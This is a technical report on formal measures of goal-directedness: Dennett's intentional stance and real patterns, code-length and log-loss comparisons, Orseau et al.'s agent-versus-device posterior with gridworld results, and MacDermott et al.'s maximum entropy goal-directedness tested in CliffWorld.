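# Measuring goal-directedness relative to an observer's computational budget

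## Background: predicting a system by its goals

Measures of goal-directedness quantify how much a system behaves as if it were pursuing a goal. In one family of measures, a system counts as goal-directed if an observer can predict it better by assuming a goal than by some other method, and the size of the improvement is its score. Prediction takes computation, so an observer with a laptop may gain more or less from assuming a goal than an observer with a data centre. A complete definition may therefore have to state the observer's budget, which is the computation the observer has available to run a predictive model. Philosophers care about goal-directedness because having goals is part of being an agent. AI safety researchers care because, as MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) observe in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, it is a critical element of many concerns about harm from AI.

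### A stone, a thermostat and a Go program

Newton's physics predicts the parabola that a falling stone traces, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the shape of the path unexplained. A thermostat can be described as a device that starts the heating whenever the temperature drops below the setting, or as an agent that aims to keep the room near the setting, and neither description is much simpler than the other. For AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, the goal-based description is much simpler. Its policy network plays at a high level even without searching ahead, so it is as reactive as the thermostat, but a mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is one short sentence.

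In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) adapt these cases from the philosopher Daniel Dennett to motivate a formal comparison of the two kinds of description. The Go case shows that a short description can take a lot of computation to use, because the sentence about winning does not name any moves. To predict a move, the observer has to work out what a strong player would do, and an observer who cannot play Go can predict little more than that the program will probably win.

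### Dennett's stances

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes the strategies behind these examples. In the physical stance, an observer predicts a system's behavior by applying the laws of physics to what it is made of and what acts on it. In the design stance, the observer ignores the physics and assumes that the system will do what its design requires. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring this way, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The method fails if something stops the clock from working as designed, such as filling it with liquid helium. In the intentional stance, the observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires.

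Formal work, including that of Orseau and colleagues, tends to leave out the design stance and to use only two kinds of model. A mechanistic model, which Orseau and colleagues call a "device", maps inputs to outputs directly, without using a goal. A goal-based model derives the outputs from a goal, beliefs about the environment and a method for choosing actions.

Dennett's thesis is that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer in the full sense. He holds that an observer is free to adopt the stance or not, but that how well it would work is an objective fact, even for observers as clever as the Martian physicists of his thought experiment. He grants that he has sometimes invited the reading that belief depends on the observer. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), a mathematical treatment of the idea, emphasises the observer's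 freedom. It treats a description by goals and beliefs as an optional perspective rather than an inherent property of the system.

Dennett raises an objection to his own view that matters a good deal for the formal measures. Suppose that the lectern in a lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with those attitudes would stay put, as the lectern does. If that makes the lectern an intentional system, then everything is one. Dennett replies that the attribution gives the observer no new predictive power. Everyone already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and somebody fitted the beliefs and desires to that knowledge afterwards. The reply is convincing, but it relies on a notion of added predictive power that the 1981 essay leaves informal.

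### Patterns and compression

Ten years later, in *Real Patterns* (1991), a paper on the status of beliefs, Dennett gave a more exact account of when a pattern is really there and when it only seems to be. He prints six frames of 900 dots, each made by a program that alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, then adds some amount of random noise. The least efficient way to transmit a frame is the bit map, which lists every dot and takes 900 bits. A frame with little noise can be described much more briefly by giving the rule and listing the dots that break it. The noisiest frame has so many exceptions that this description is no shorter than the bit map.

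Dennett counts a pattern in some data as real if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". By this criterion, beliefs and desires are real to the extent that they compress a record of what people do. The criterion can be made into a formal measure because bits can be counted. One can ask how many bits a description saves, and whether a description that mentions goals saves more than one that does not.

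Yet several of Dennett's own examples depend on how much calculation a prediction takes, which the criterion leaves out. In one, two observers, Jones and Brown, bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple rule and accepts a high error rate. Brown has found a further pattern in what Jones regards as noise, and makes fewer errors, but has to work much harder for each prediction. Dennett refuses to call Brown's pattern the real one. Both observers get rich, and the choice between their methods depends on how dangerous errors are and how much calculation the observer can do.

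The other example comes from the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of cells that switch on and off by a single fixed rule. It is possible in principle to build a computer inside this grid, on the order of 10^13 cells in size, and have it play chess. Given the starting configuration, the rule predicts every cell perfectly, so attributing a goal to the system can't make the predictions more accurate, but it can reduce the computation they require. An observer who recognizes the chess player can predict its play by looking for White's best move. Applying the rule instead would mean following a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand generations, by Dennett's estimate, or about 10^18 updates. A criterion that counts only the length of descriptions does not measure this difference in computation.

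*Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* (Gładziejewski, 2025) distinguishes how far a string can be compressed from which compression is best to use. The first is a mathematical fact that doesn't depend on the observer, while the second depends on the observer's aims and limits, including how much computation it takes to use the compression. A budget-relative measure is an attempt to treat the second question as exactly as the first.

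### Log loss and code length

If a predictor assigns probability *p* to the event that occurs, its log loss is −log *p*, measured in bits for base-2 logarithms and in nats for natural logarithms (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The loss is close to zero when a confident prediction is correct and infinite when an event with predicted probability zero occurs, which is why goal-based models usually allow the agent to make some mistakes.

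Log loss also measures encoding length. An ideal code built on the predictor uses −log₂ *p* bits for an event of probability *p*, so the total loss over a history is the number of bits needed to record it with the predictor's help, and better predictions make the record shorter. If a quarter of the dots in one of Dennett's frames are flipped at random, an observer who knows the rule and the noise rate needs about 0.81 bits per dot, or 730 bits instead of 900. At a noise rate of one half, the observer needs all 900 bits.

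The rule itself has to count as well. Otherwise an observer could write the entire frame into the "rule" and claim that no bits remained. The two-part code length therefore adds the bits that describe the model to the bits that describe the data with the model's help. Gładziejewski illustrates the sum with the string 0110111001101110:

| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
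| Repeat 01 eight times | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Repeat 01101111 twice | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| The string itself | 16 | 0 | 16 |

The second model does best because it is fairly short and still fits the string fairly well. Repeating the string's own first half, 01101110, would do better still, at 8 bits. The example is deliberately rough. It leaves out the bits needed for the instruction to repeat, and it counts one bit per error without counting the bits needed to give the error's position. Naming one place in sixteen takes four bits, and at that rate the second model would need 16 bits and save nothing. Small savings on short records can therefore depend entirely on the coding scheme.

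Dennett remarks that in chess the intentional stance usually eliminates only ninety per cent of the legal moves. An observer who spreads probability evenly over the remaining tenth saves log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits per move, compared with one who treats all legal moves as equally likely. This adds up to 133 bits over forty moves. A program that picks out the sensible tenth is surely longer than that, so for a single game, describing the goal takes more bits than it saves. Over enough games, the accumulated savings exceed the program's length, which stays the same.

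A Bayesian prior that favours short models has nearly the same effect as adding each model's length to its log loss. Orseau and colleagues give a mechanistic model of length ℓ bits a prior weight of 2^−ℓ and predict with the weighted mixture of all such models. The mixture assigns the observed outputs at least 2^−ℓ times the probability that any model of length ℓ assigns them, so its log loss exceeds that model's by at most ℓ bits.

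The limiting case of code length is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. This length depends on the programming language, but for any two general-purpose languages it differs by at most a constant, which is roughly the length of a translator from one to the other and is the same for every object. The choice of language therefore matters little for very long records but can determine the result for short ones. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) stress in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the constant can be arbitrarily large, since somebody could design a language in which a favoured hypothesis can be written as a single symbol. Kolmogorov complexity is also a poor fit for an observer with a limited computational budget, because no algorithm computes it in general and it sets no limit on how long the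 shortest program may run.

### The vacuity problem

A policy is the rule, possibly random, that gives a system's outputs from its past inputs and outputs. A utility function represents the system's goal by scoring outcomes or whole histories. In *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, the agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, and the utility functions *u* and *au* + *b* represent the same preferences for any positive *a*. Real agents do not always find the best policy, so Armstrong and Mindermann define a planner as a function that takes a utility function and returns a policy. The planner represents all of the agent's rationality, irrationality and bias, and a perfect maximiser is one possible planner.

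Any system's behaviour is optimal for some utility function, so the test these definitions suggest, which counts a system as goal-directed if such a function exists, cannot distinguish goal-directed systems from others. For any history, a utility function that equals 1 for that history and 0 for every other makes whatever the system did optimal. The construction also works for a deterministic policy, which always gives the same action in the same state. Armstrong and Mindermann define a reward of 1 for the action that the policy takes in each state and 0 for any other action. A planner that always chooses the action with the largest immediate reward then reproduces the policy exactly.

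The AI researcher Rohin Shah argued that rational consistency alone does not make a system goal-directed. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, an online reply that accepts his argument as technically sound, condenses it to two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and some behaviour is not goal-directed. It follows that maximising some utility function does not make behaviour goal-directed.

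Dennett's lectern is an example of the same trick, because its desires are fitted to its behavior after the fact. Code length shows the problem with this when the history is, for example, the outcome of 100 fair coin tosses. A utility function that singles out this sequence has to contain it, so the function takes about 100 bits to write down, which is no shorter than the plain record. Dennett makes a similar point in a footnote to the 1991 paper. One could "describe" a frame by giving it a one-letter name, but a system with names for all possible 900-dot frames needs names of 900 bits. By contrast, AlphaGo's goal of winning has the same short description however many games the observer has to record.

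Attributing a goal to a system is useful if it shortens the description of what the system does. A goal can do this without being the system's true goal, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity alone cannot identify the true one.

### The advantage at a given budget

Most of the proposals for measuring goal-directedness by prediction share a form. Let *T* be the observer's budget. Then

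**Advantage(*T*) = B(*T*) − G(*T*)**

Here B(*T*) and G(*T*) are the shortest code lengths that any baseline model and any goal-based model, respectively, achieve within the budget. Both lengths include the description of the model and its log loss on the behaviour. The advantage is positive when using the goal shortens the code. This report uses this shared notation to compare the proposals, but it is not a published definition, and some proposals have to be adapted slightly to fit it.

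The measure of MacDermott and colleagues is a simple example. A mouse can go left or right, and goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Random guessing has a log loss of 0.69 nats per move, and the best prediction based on the goal of getting the cheese has a loss of 0.50, so the advantage is 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69 nats. The formula includes no penalty for the length of the goal's description and no limit on computation. Orseau and colleagues compare a mixture of agents with a mixture of devices and report the probability that the system is an agent. If both hypotheses are initially equally likely, the base-2 logarithm of the final odds is the difference between the two code lengths in bits, so an advantage of 10 bits means odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of an agent.

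A goal-based model's score depends on the baseline it is compared with. Against random choice, even the stone would score well, since "it wants to reach the ground" at least gets the direction right. A restricted class of mechanistic models is harder to beat, but then the score depends on the restriction. In the grid-world experiments of Orseau and colleagues, for instance, the mechanistic models are devices that react only to the cell in front of them and their own last move. At the other extreme, the baseline could include every program that runs within the budget. A goal-based model that fits the budget is one of those programs, so its advantage can never exceed zero if bits are counted the same way for both.

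The measured advantage of predicting a system by its goals depends on whether the observer's budget includes planning, the computation that gets from a goal to an action. In Go, planning is almost all of the effort. If the budget includes it, an observer with little computing power can use only a weak planner, and the advantage shrinks. But Orseau and colleagues note that if devices are penalised for computing time while agents are not penalised for planning, everything may look like an agent. The planner's description must also count, because Armstrong and Mindermann construct a planner that ignores its utility function and returns one fixed policy, so the planner alone determines the behaviour. The budget *T* does not include finding a good utility function, which often takes much more computation than using one.

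As the coin-toss example showed, an observer who may use any utility function without penalty can find one that fits any history perfectly. To prevent this, the observer can penalise long utility functions or fix a small class of them in advance. Orseau and colleagues fix a class of four goals, one for each coloured balloon in the grid. A small class makes the calculation easy, but a system with a goal outside the class may be mistaken for a device.

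Finally, *T* can stand for different resources, such as running time, memory, or data from which to learn the model, and limits on these do not always favour the same description. In the example of the chess player in the Game of Life, an observer with the starting grid and unlimited time needs only Conway's rule, but one with only a few minutes has much to gain from thinking about chess.

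## Comparing an agent hypothesis with a device hypothesis

Orseau and colleagues treat agency as relative to an observer. Two observers watching the same system can disagree about whether it is an agent because they have different background knowledge and because one may apply goal-based explanations more efficiently than the other. Their proposed observer is an artificial reasoner that uses only the system's inputs and outputs to compute a subjective probability that the system is an agent.

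The goal-based half of the calculation is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a utility function that would explain the observed behaviour. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) used a similar method to model how people infer intentions. In its first experiment, 16 participants watched short animations of a dot moving through a maze and judged which of three marked places it was heading for. A model that assumed roughly rational planning predicted their answers well. But the instructions had told participants that each dot was an intelligent alien with a goal, so they didn't have to decide whether it was an agent. For that decision, the paper sketched a two-level model, like the one in the 2018 proposal, in which the observer weighs intentional against non-intentional models of the motion and also weighs the specific explanations within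 each kind.

### The two mixtures

A device gives a probability for each possible next output, based on the history so far. The observer does not know which device it might be watching, so it gives each device *d* in some class a prior weight w(*d*) and averages their predictions:

**P(outputs | device) = Σ w(*d*) · P(outputs | *d*)**

The inputs are taken as fixed throughout. As the record grows, Bayes' rule moves weight towards the devices that have predicted well.

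The agent hypothesis takes more work to evaluate because a utility function does not by itself give probabilities for actions. The observer also needs a model of the environment, which can be a single known environment or a mixture that the agent learns about as it acts. The utility function scores each step between 0 and 1, and later scores count for less. For each available action, the observer calculates the expected total utility if the agent takes that action now and acts optimally afterwards. The best actions are those with the highest expected total.

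Since real systems make mistakes, Orseau and colleagues assume that the agent takes one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and one of the others with probability ε, dividing each probability equally within its group. Computer scientists call this an ε-greedy policy. The observer doesn't know ε either, and averages over all values from 0 to 1 with equal weight. If the agent took a best action on *k* of *T* steps (here *T* counts steps, not the budget), the average has a closed form:

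**∫₀¹ (1 − ε)^k ε^(T−k) dε = 1 / [(T + 1) · C(T, k)]**

C(*T*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* steps out of *T*. To get the probability of the actual outputs, the observer divides this by the number of best actions at each step where the agent took one, and by the number of other actions at each step where it did not.

Suppose there are four actions, twenty steps and a single best action at every step. Guessing at random has a log loss of 20 ln 4, or 27.7 nats. Under the right goal, the model has a log loss of ln 21, about 3.0 nats, for a system that always takes the best action. The loss is 18.2 nats if the system takes the best action in fifteen of the twenty steps, and 29.2 if it does so in five, the number expected by chance. The goal therefore remains useful for prediction even when the system makes many mistakes, but the model does slightly worse than guessing when the system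 ignores the goal.

Dividing probability equally among the best actions also prevents a trivial goal, a constant utility function, from predicting better than chance. Such a function makes all four actions best, so the observer must give each a probability of one quarter. The equal division does not penalize a utility function fitted to the exact path, and only a low prior weight can keep the observer from favoring it.

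The last two steps are short. The observer averages over goals, with a weight for each utility function, to get P(outputs | agent). It then gives the two mixtures equal prior probability and applies Bayes' rule:

**P(agent | outputs) = P(outputs | agent) / [P(outputs | agent) + P(outputs | device)]**

Bayes' rule normally compares hypotheses of which at most one is true, but the agent and device hypotheses may not be mutually exclusive. *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, which shares an author with the 2018 paper, denies that mechanistic and goal-based descriptions are "two competing hypotheses" and calls them two kinds of explanation for the same behaviour. Orseau and colleagues take a similar position. They hold that every physical system can be described either way, and that the posterior expresses how much sense it makes for a given observer to call the system an agent. A posterior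 of 0.99 therefore expresses a strong preference for one description rather than near-certainty about a hidden fact.

### The gridworld experiment

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a small grid with walls and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta). The system is a triangle that can move up, down, left or right. The experimenter steers it along a chosen path, and the observer then scores the path under both mixtures.

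A device here reacts only to its own last action and the cell in front of it, which can be a wall, empty or one of the four balloons, so there are 6 × 4 = 24 possible contexts. A deterministic device is a table with one action for each context, which gives 4^24, or about 3 × 10^14, possible tables. The observer can avoid going through them all by keeping a separate count of actions for each context. If a context has come up *n* times and a certain action has followed *m* times, the observer predicts that action with probability (*m* + 1)/(*n* + 4). If the system takes the same action each time a context comes up, the predicted probability of that action starts at 1/4 and rises to 2/5 after one occurrence and 1/2 after two.

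On the agent side, each of the four balloon goals has a prior weight of one quarter. Reaching the balloon is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0. The agent knows the whole map, so false or incomplete beliefs, which matter a lot in Dennett's account, play no part. Orseau and colleagues report these log losses, in nats:

| Path | Device | Agent | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles, 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device, by 19.5 |
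| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent, by 6.9 |
| Slow route to the blue balloon, 66 steps | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent, by 11.5 |
| Changing goals, agent model with switching | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent, by 34.2 |
| Changing goals, agent model without switching | 64.49 | 92.14 | Device, by 27.7 |
| Random moves, 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, by 2.5 |

For the straight path, the difference is 6.85 nats (9.9 bits), or odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. A device can also reproduce a straight path fairly easily by repeating its last action, which limits the difference.

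We can roughly check the circling result by hand. If a system goes through four contexts, meets each six or seven times in 25 steps and always reacts the same way to a given context, the counting rule gives a log loss of about 18 nats, most of it from the first few visits, when the observer is still learning the pattern. Guessing would give 34.7 nats. The agent mixture does worse than guessing, at 37.48 nats, as expected for a path that leads to none of the balloons.

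The system takes 66 steps on the slow route to the blue balloon, which is 36 steps away, yet the odds in favour of an agent are close to 100,000 to 1, far higher than for the perfect route to the magenta balloon. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon is hard to reach, which makes up for the detours. The longer record also matters because a small advantage per step accumulates over more steps. The posterior measures how strong the evidence is that one class of models predicts better than the other. This makes it a poor measure of how goal-directed a system is, since a clumsy system watched for a long time can score higher than a perfect one watched briefly.

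The random path exposes a different weakness. The posterior can strongly favor one description even when neither is useful. Guessing each move has a log loss of 138.6 nats over 100 steps, and both mixtures do worse. The posterior for a device is still 0.92, because the observer has to divide its belief between two options and the device mixture has a slightly lower log loss. Comparing both log losses with that of guessing reveals the problem.

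Orseau and colleagues also steer the triangle along the walls, and the device mixture wins easily. They find that the impression of agency fades once one sees the rule (when there is a wall in front, turn right), though one might be tempted to say the system "wants to avoid walls". The experiment does not quite test this, because avoiding walls is not one of the four goals. I expect the device mixture would still win if it were.

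If a system's only goal is to avoid walls, two or three moves are equally good at most steps, so the goal is little help in predicting the next move, while the rule specifies a single move.

Orseau and colleagues leave open how far such verdicts agree with human ones. *Mental inference*, a psychological study of how people judge what kind of mind they are watching, offers some indirect support for agreement. Its participants accurately inferred an agent's mental capacities from a few seconds of animation, and its model, like the 2018 one, uses Bayesian inference to choose among models of the agent. However, the study compares different kinds of minds with one another, not with mechanisms.

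### Changing goals on the way

On the path with a change of goal, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. None of the four goals explains this path well, because under each one a long stretch of it consists of mistakes. The device mixture beats the agent mixture by 27.7 nats, or odds of about a trillion to one.

Baker and colleagues found that people allow for an agent changing its goal. In their first two experiments, the model that best fitted participants' judgements gave the agent a small chance of doing so after every action. Orseau and colleagues allow for goal changes with a technique from data compression. *Context Tree Switching* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) compares two ways of combining models. An ordinary weighted mixture predicts almost as well as the best single model in the class. A switching mixture averages over sequences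 of models, so it predicts almost as well as the best sequence, if that sequence rarely changes models. The number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the record, but an algorithm that updates one weight per model computes the exact average in time proportional to the number of models times the number of steps.

The probability of a switch falls over time. In the gridworld it is 1/(*t* + 1) at step *t*, which keeps the extra log loss below ln(*t* + 1) if the system never changes its goal. For *m* switches among *N* models over *n* steps, Veness and colleagues prove that the extra code length is at most (*m* + 1)(log₂ *N* + log₂ *n*) bits. With four goals, sixty steps and one switch, this bound is about 16 bits, or 11 nats. Switching lowers the agent mixture's loss on the path by 62 nats, which is much more than the bound. The observer has to calculate more, however, because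 the closed form for ε does not combine well with switching. Orseau and colleagues replace it with fifty fixed values, which multiplies the work of scoring a path by fifty.

If the observer allows the agent's goal to switch, the odds are about 700 trillion to one in favour of an agent. The path and the device mixture are the same as before, and only the observer's assumption about how long goals last has changed. This is the paper's clearest demonstration that the verdict depends on the observer's assumptions.

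Allowing more goal switches does not always improve a model's predictions. In their third experiment, Baker and colleagues showed participants one or more complete paths by the same alien and asked which route it would take from a new starting point. A model in which the alien passes through a fixed subgoal correlated with the answers at 0.96. An extended version of the changing-goals model reached only 0.54, because it treated every detour as an arbitrary change of goal and predicted more of them. This weakness hardly affects the gridworld scores, which measure how well a model predicts the next move on a single path.

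### How much depends on the model classes

The scores also depend on how the agent model treats mistakes. When an ε-greedy agent fails to take a best action, it is as likely to turn back as to make a harmless sidestep. Baker and colleagues make an action less likely the worse it is for the agent, which seems closer to how people and animals make mistakes. On the slow route, where mistakes are frequent, their version might well favour the agent hypothesis even more strongly.

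The devices have no access to their position, so they cannot learn a route that requires different actions in places that look alike. Suppose a device had access to its row and column, and a system repeated the same twenty-step route to a balloon, with two equally good moves at ten of the steps. On the first journey every cell is new to the device mixture, and its loss is 27.7 nats against 11.4 for the agent mixture. But the device mixture learns the route cell by cell, while the agent mixture never learns which of two equally good moves the system makes, so its loss grows by 6.9 nats on every journey. By the twenty-first journey the device mixture is ahead, with a total loss of 152.3 nats against 153.0, even though the system has not changed. If the system started each journey from a different cell, the agent mixture would keep its advantage for much longer, since only the device mixture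 would have to learn the new cells.

A richer class of devices can thus reverse the classification. Orseau and colleagues mention a speed prior, which gives less weight to slow programs, and suggest a prior that depends on the observer's computational limits, but their experiment uses neither. It represents the observer's limits only through hand-chosen classes, with 24 contexts, four goals and a known map. The likelihoods do not include the time needed to look up a table or plan a route, and the observer solves the planning problem for each goal before scoring starts. The paper therefore supports half of its opening claim, that agency as defined there varies with the observer's prior assumptions. It does not show how the observer's efficiency affects agency, because the experiment does not vary that efficiency.

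Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, object that earlier definitions are hard to compute outside toy settings. They keep the ratio of likelihoods but change both hypotheses. For the agent hypothesis, they draw a reward function at random and take a policy that is optimal or nearly optimal for it. In one version, only a few transitions carry any reward, to represent a preference for simple goals. For the device hypothesis, they replace the device mixture with policies drawn uniformly from all possible ones. They then train a classifier to tell the two groups apart and convert its probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), which avoids summing over every reward function. In random decision problems with ten states and four actions, the most useful feature for the classifier was whether a policy stayed in the same state, which the optimal and near-optimal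 policies did less often.

The uniform baseline makes the calculation much easier, but Xu and Rivera call the device mixture more elegant. They also warn that random policies may be so easy to recognise that the classifier's outputs cluster near 0 and 1, and they propose intermediate baselines as a remedy. Uniform sampling also makes every deterministic policy equally probable, so a policy that follows a simple rule, such as turning right at every wall, is no more probable than an arbitrary table of actions. The comparison therefore no longer tests whether a simple mechanism would explain the behaviour as well as a goal does.

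## Measuring how far a goal improves on random prediction

MacDermott and colleagues also compare a goal with random choice. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much an observer's log loss falls, compared with random prediction, when the observer assumes that the system pursues a particular utility function more or less well. MEG therefore gives a degree of goal-directedness, whereas the posterior of Orseau and colleagues gives the probability that the system is an agent. But MEG has no device hypothesis, so it cannot distinguish a planner from a simple mechanism that reaches the same outcomes.

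### From a causal model to a score

The calculation starts from a causal model, which consists of a graph and a set of probability distributions. The graph's nodes are variables and its arrows are direct causal influences. Each variable has a probability distribution given the variables that point to it. The mouse example has three variables: the cheese's position, the mouse's move, and the outcome, which is whether the mouse gets the cheese. The cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, its position influences the move, and the position and move together determine the outcome. The observer picks the move as a possible decision and the outcome as a possible target, then adds a utility function of the target, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. This utility function is a hypothesis about the mouse and does not change the original graph.

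A utility function does not specify how successfully the mouse pursues it, so MEG covers every level of success. For each expected utility that some policy could attain, the observer takes the most random policy (the one with the highest entropy) that attains it. The reasoning is that an observer who knows only how well the system does should assume nothing else about it.

For a single decision, these policies give each action a probability proportional to exp(β × the action's expected utility). The number β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the choice is random, a large β puts nearly all the probability on the best action, and a negative β favours the worst. If *q* is such a policy and a decision offers *n* actions, then

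**MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( log *q*(action) − log(1/*n*) ) ]**

The sum runs over the decisions, and the average is over the histories that the system's actual policy produces.

A mouse that goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8 has an expected utility of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The model predicts a move towards the cheese with probability e^β/(e^β + e^−β), which equals 0.8 when β = ln 2. This value of β gives the score of 0.19 nats quoted earlier. For a mouse that always reaches the cheese, the best β is infinite and the score is 0.69 nats, or 1 bit.

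### Fitting the rationality parameter

When a system makes many decisions in a row, the value of an action depends on what follows it. MacDermott and colleagues calculate these values with soft value iteration, which works backwards from the last step. At the last step, the value of an action is its expected utility. At each earlier step, it is the expected immediate utility plus the "soft" value of the next situation, (1/β) log Σ exp(β × value), where the sum runs over the actions available in that situation. The soft value is close to the value of the best next action when β is large and positive, but at smaller positive β it also rises noticeably with the number of good alternatives.

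The algorithm starts with a value of β, runs soft value iteration, and compares the average utility that the system earns with the average that the model policy would earn. It multiplies the difference by a step size, adds the result to β, and repeats. The difference is the slope of the model's predictive accuracy with respect to β, and the accuracy curve has a single peak, so the updates move β to the value with the highest accuracy. For the 0.8 mouse, starting at β = 0 with a step size of 1, the model earns 0 and the mouse earns 0.6, so β becomes 0.6. The model now earns 0.54, β rises to 0.66, and further steps bring it towards ln 2, or about 0.693.

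The slope depends on the system's policy only through the average utility it earns. For a given utility function and environment, two policies that earn the same average therefore get the same score, even if their actions differ. The score measures how much randomness a policy has to give up to earn that average.

### What the definition guarantees

MacDermott and colleagues prove that adding a constant to the utility function, or multiplying it by any number except zero, leaves the score unchanged. This result would not hold if the observer fixed β in advance. With β = 1, the model's log loss for the mouse that always reaches the cheese would be 0.13 nats, and doubling the utilities would cut it to 0.018, although the preferences are the same. Fitting β avoids this, because doubling the utilities halves the fitted value.

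The multiplier may also be negative, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 nats as well. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident. They mention that one could add a minus sign to the score of any policy that does worse than random.

Random choice scores zero, and the maximum is the sum of log *n* over all decisions, which a policy gets if it is the only optimal one. If two of four moves are equally good, even perfect play adds only ln 2 to the score at that step, because the model cannot predict which of the two the system will take. The maximum grows with the number of decisions, so a clumsy system in a long task can outscore a perfect one in a short task. The Bayesian posterior has a similar problem. Dividing the score by its maximum would make tasks of different lengths easier to compare. On that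 scale, the 0.8 mouse gets 28 per cent.

A system scores zero for any utility function whose value it cannot affect. All its policies then have the same expected utility, so the most random policy that attains it is to choose actions uniformly at random. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) question whether this zero shows that the system lacks the goal.

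### Goals that serve other goals

An observer with no particular utility function in mind can choose some target variables and take the highest score under any utility function of them. Suppose that a system's decisions affect a distant variable only through some nearer variables, and that once the nearer ones are known, the decisions carry no further information about the distant one. MacDermott and colleagues prove that, by this measure, the system is at least as goal-directed towards the nearer variables as towards the distant one.

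The proof translates one utility function into another. Suppose getting the cheese raises the mouse's chance of surviving the winter from 50 to 90 per cent, and its move doesn't otherwise affect survival. A utility function that assigns 1 to survival and 0 to death then gives every policy the same expected utility as one that assigns 0.9 to getting the cheese and 0.5 to not getting it. The two functions therefore have the same maximum entropy policies and yield the same predictions, so the observer can match any score for survival with a score for cheese.

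MacDermott and colleagues call the nearer variables pseudo-terminal goals, because the system appears to want them for their own sake. An observer can therefore find evidence of a plan for next week by testing for goals that concern tomorrow. The same theorem means that an observer cannot tell from a high score whether the system wants the cheese for its own sake or as a means to something else.

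For systems that take instructions, the target has to include the instruction. For example, suppose a robot always obeys an instruction to go left or right, and both instructions are equally common. If its final position is the only target, the robot scores zero, because it ends up on each side half the time, as a random robot would. If the target includes both the position and the instruction, it scores the full 0.69 nats.

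### Tests in CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested the algorithms in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping on the cliff that runs along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind also pushes it up one square. Each step on the goal is worth +10, each step on a cliff square −10, and each step anywhere else −1.

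They calculated two scores for every policy. The known-utility score uses the environment's own rewards. The unknown-utility score uses whatever utility function of the squares predicts best, as found by gradient steps on a small neural network with 256 hidden units. In one experiment the policy was ε-greedy, with ε from 0.1 to 0.9. In the other it was optimal, but the goal region grew from one square to four, which made the task easier. The appendix gives these scores, in nats:

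| Policy | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, goal of 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, goal of 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, goal of 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, goal of 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

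As the goal region grows, more policies do well, so doing well is weaker evidence that a policy is pursuing the goal, and the known-utility score falls. This does not explain why the score rises when the region grows from three squares to four. The unknown-utility score stays high throughout because the optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewards only those squares is harder to satisfy, so it predicts the path better than the environment's own rewards do.

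Both scores fall towards zero as the policy becomes more random, but the known-utility score starts surprisingly low. If the two experiments share their other settings, an error rate of 0.1 cuts it from 37.8 nats to 2.4. Under the ε-greedy model that Orseau and colleagues use, an agent with four actions, one of them best, and a 10 per cent error rate would keep 69 per cent of the maximum. The cliff probably explains the difference. A soft-optimal agent rarely makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward, while an ε-greedy agent makes them as often as minor ones. Its falls from the cliff lower its average reward, which alone determines the known-utility score. The network avoids much of this drop in score by finding a different utility function, under which the same mistakes lose less.

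A network with 256 hidden units has more than enough parameters to give each of the 40 squares its own utility, and MEG has no penalty for the number of parameters. A high unknown-utility score may therefore reflect the network's fit to a path as much as a goal.

### Bad at a goal, or without one

A weak chess player wants to win as much as a strong one does. *Focus* (adamShimi, 2020), an online post, therefore proposes comparing a system with every policy that a learning algorithm might produce for a goal, given more or less training, and measuring its distance from the nearest one. In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah accepts the motive, since if only optimal play counted, AlphaGo would have lost its goal when its successor AlphaZero beat it. But he objects that enough training to visit every state gives a policy too much information. By that standard, someone who likes sweet things and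 tries an unfamiliar fruit that turns out to be bitter would appear to be acting against their goal.

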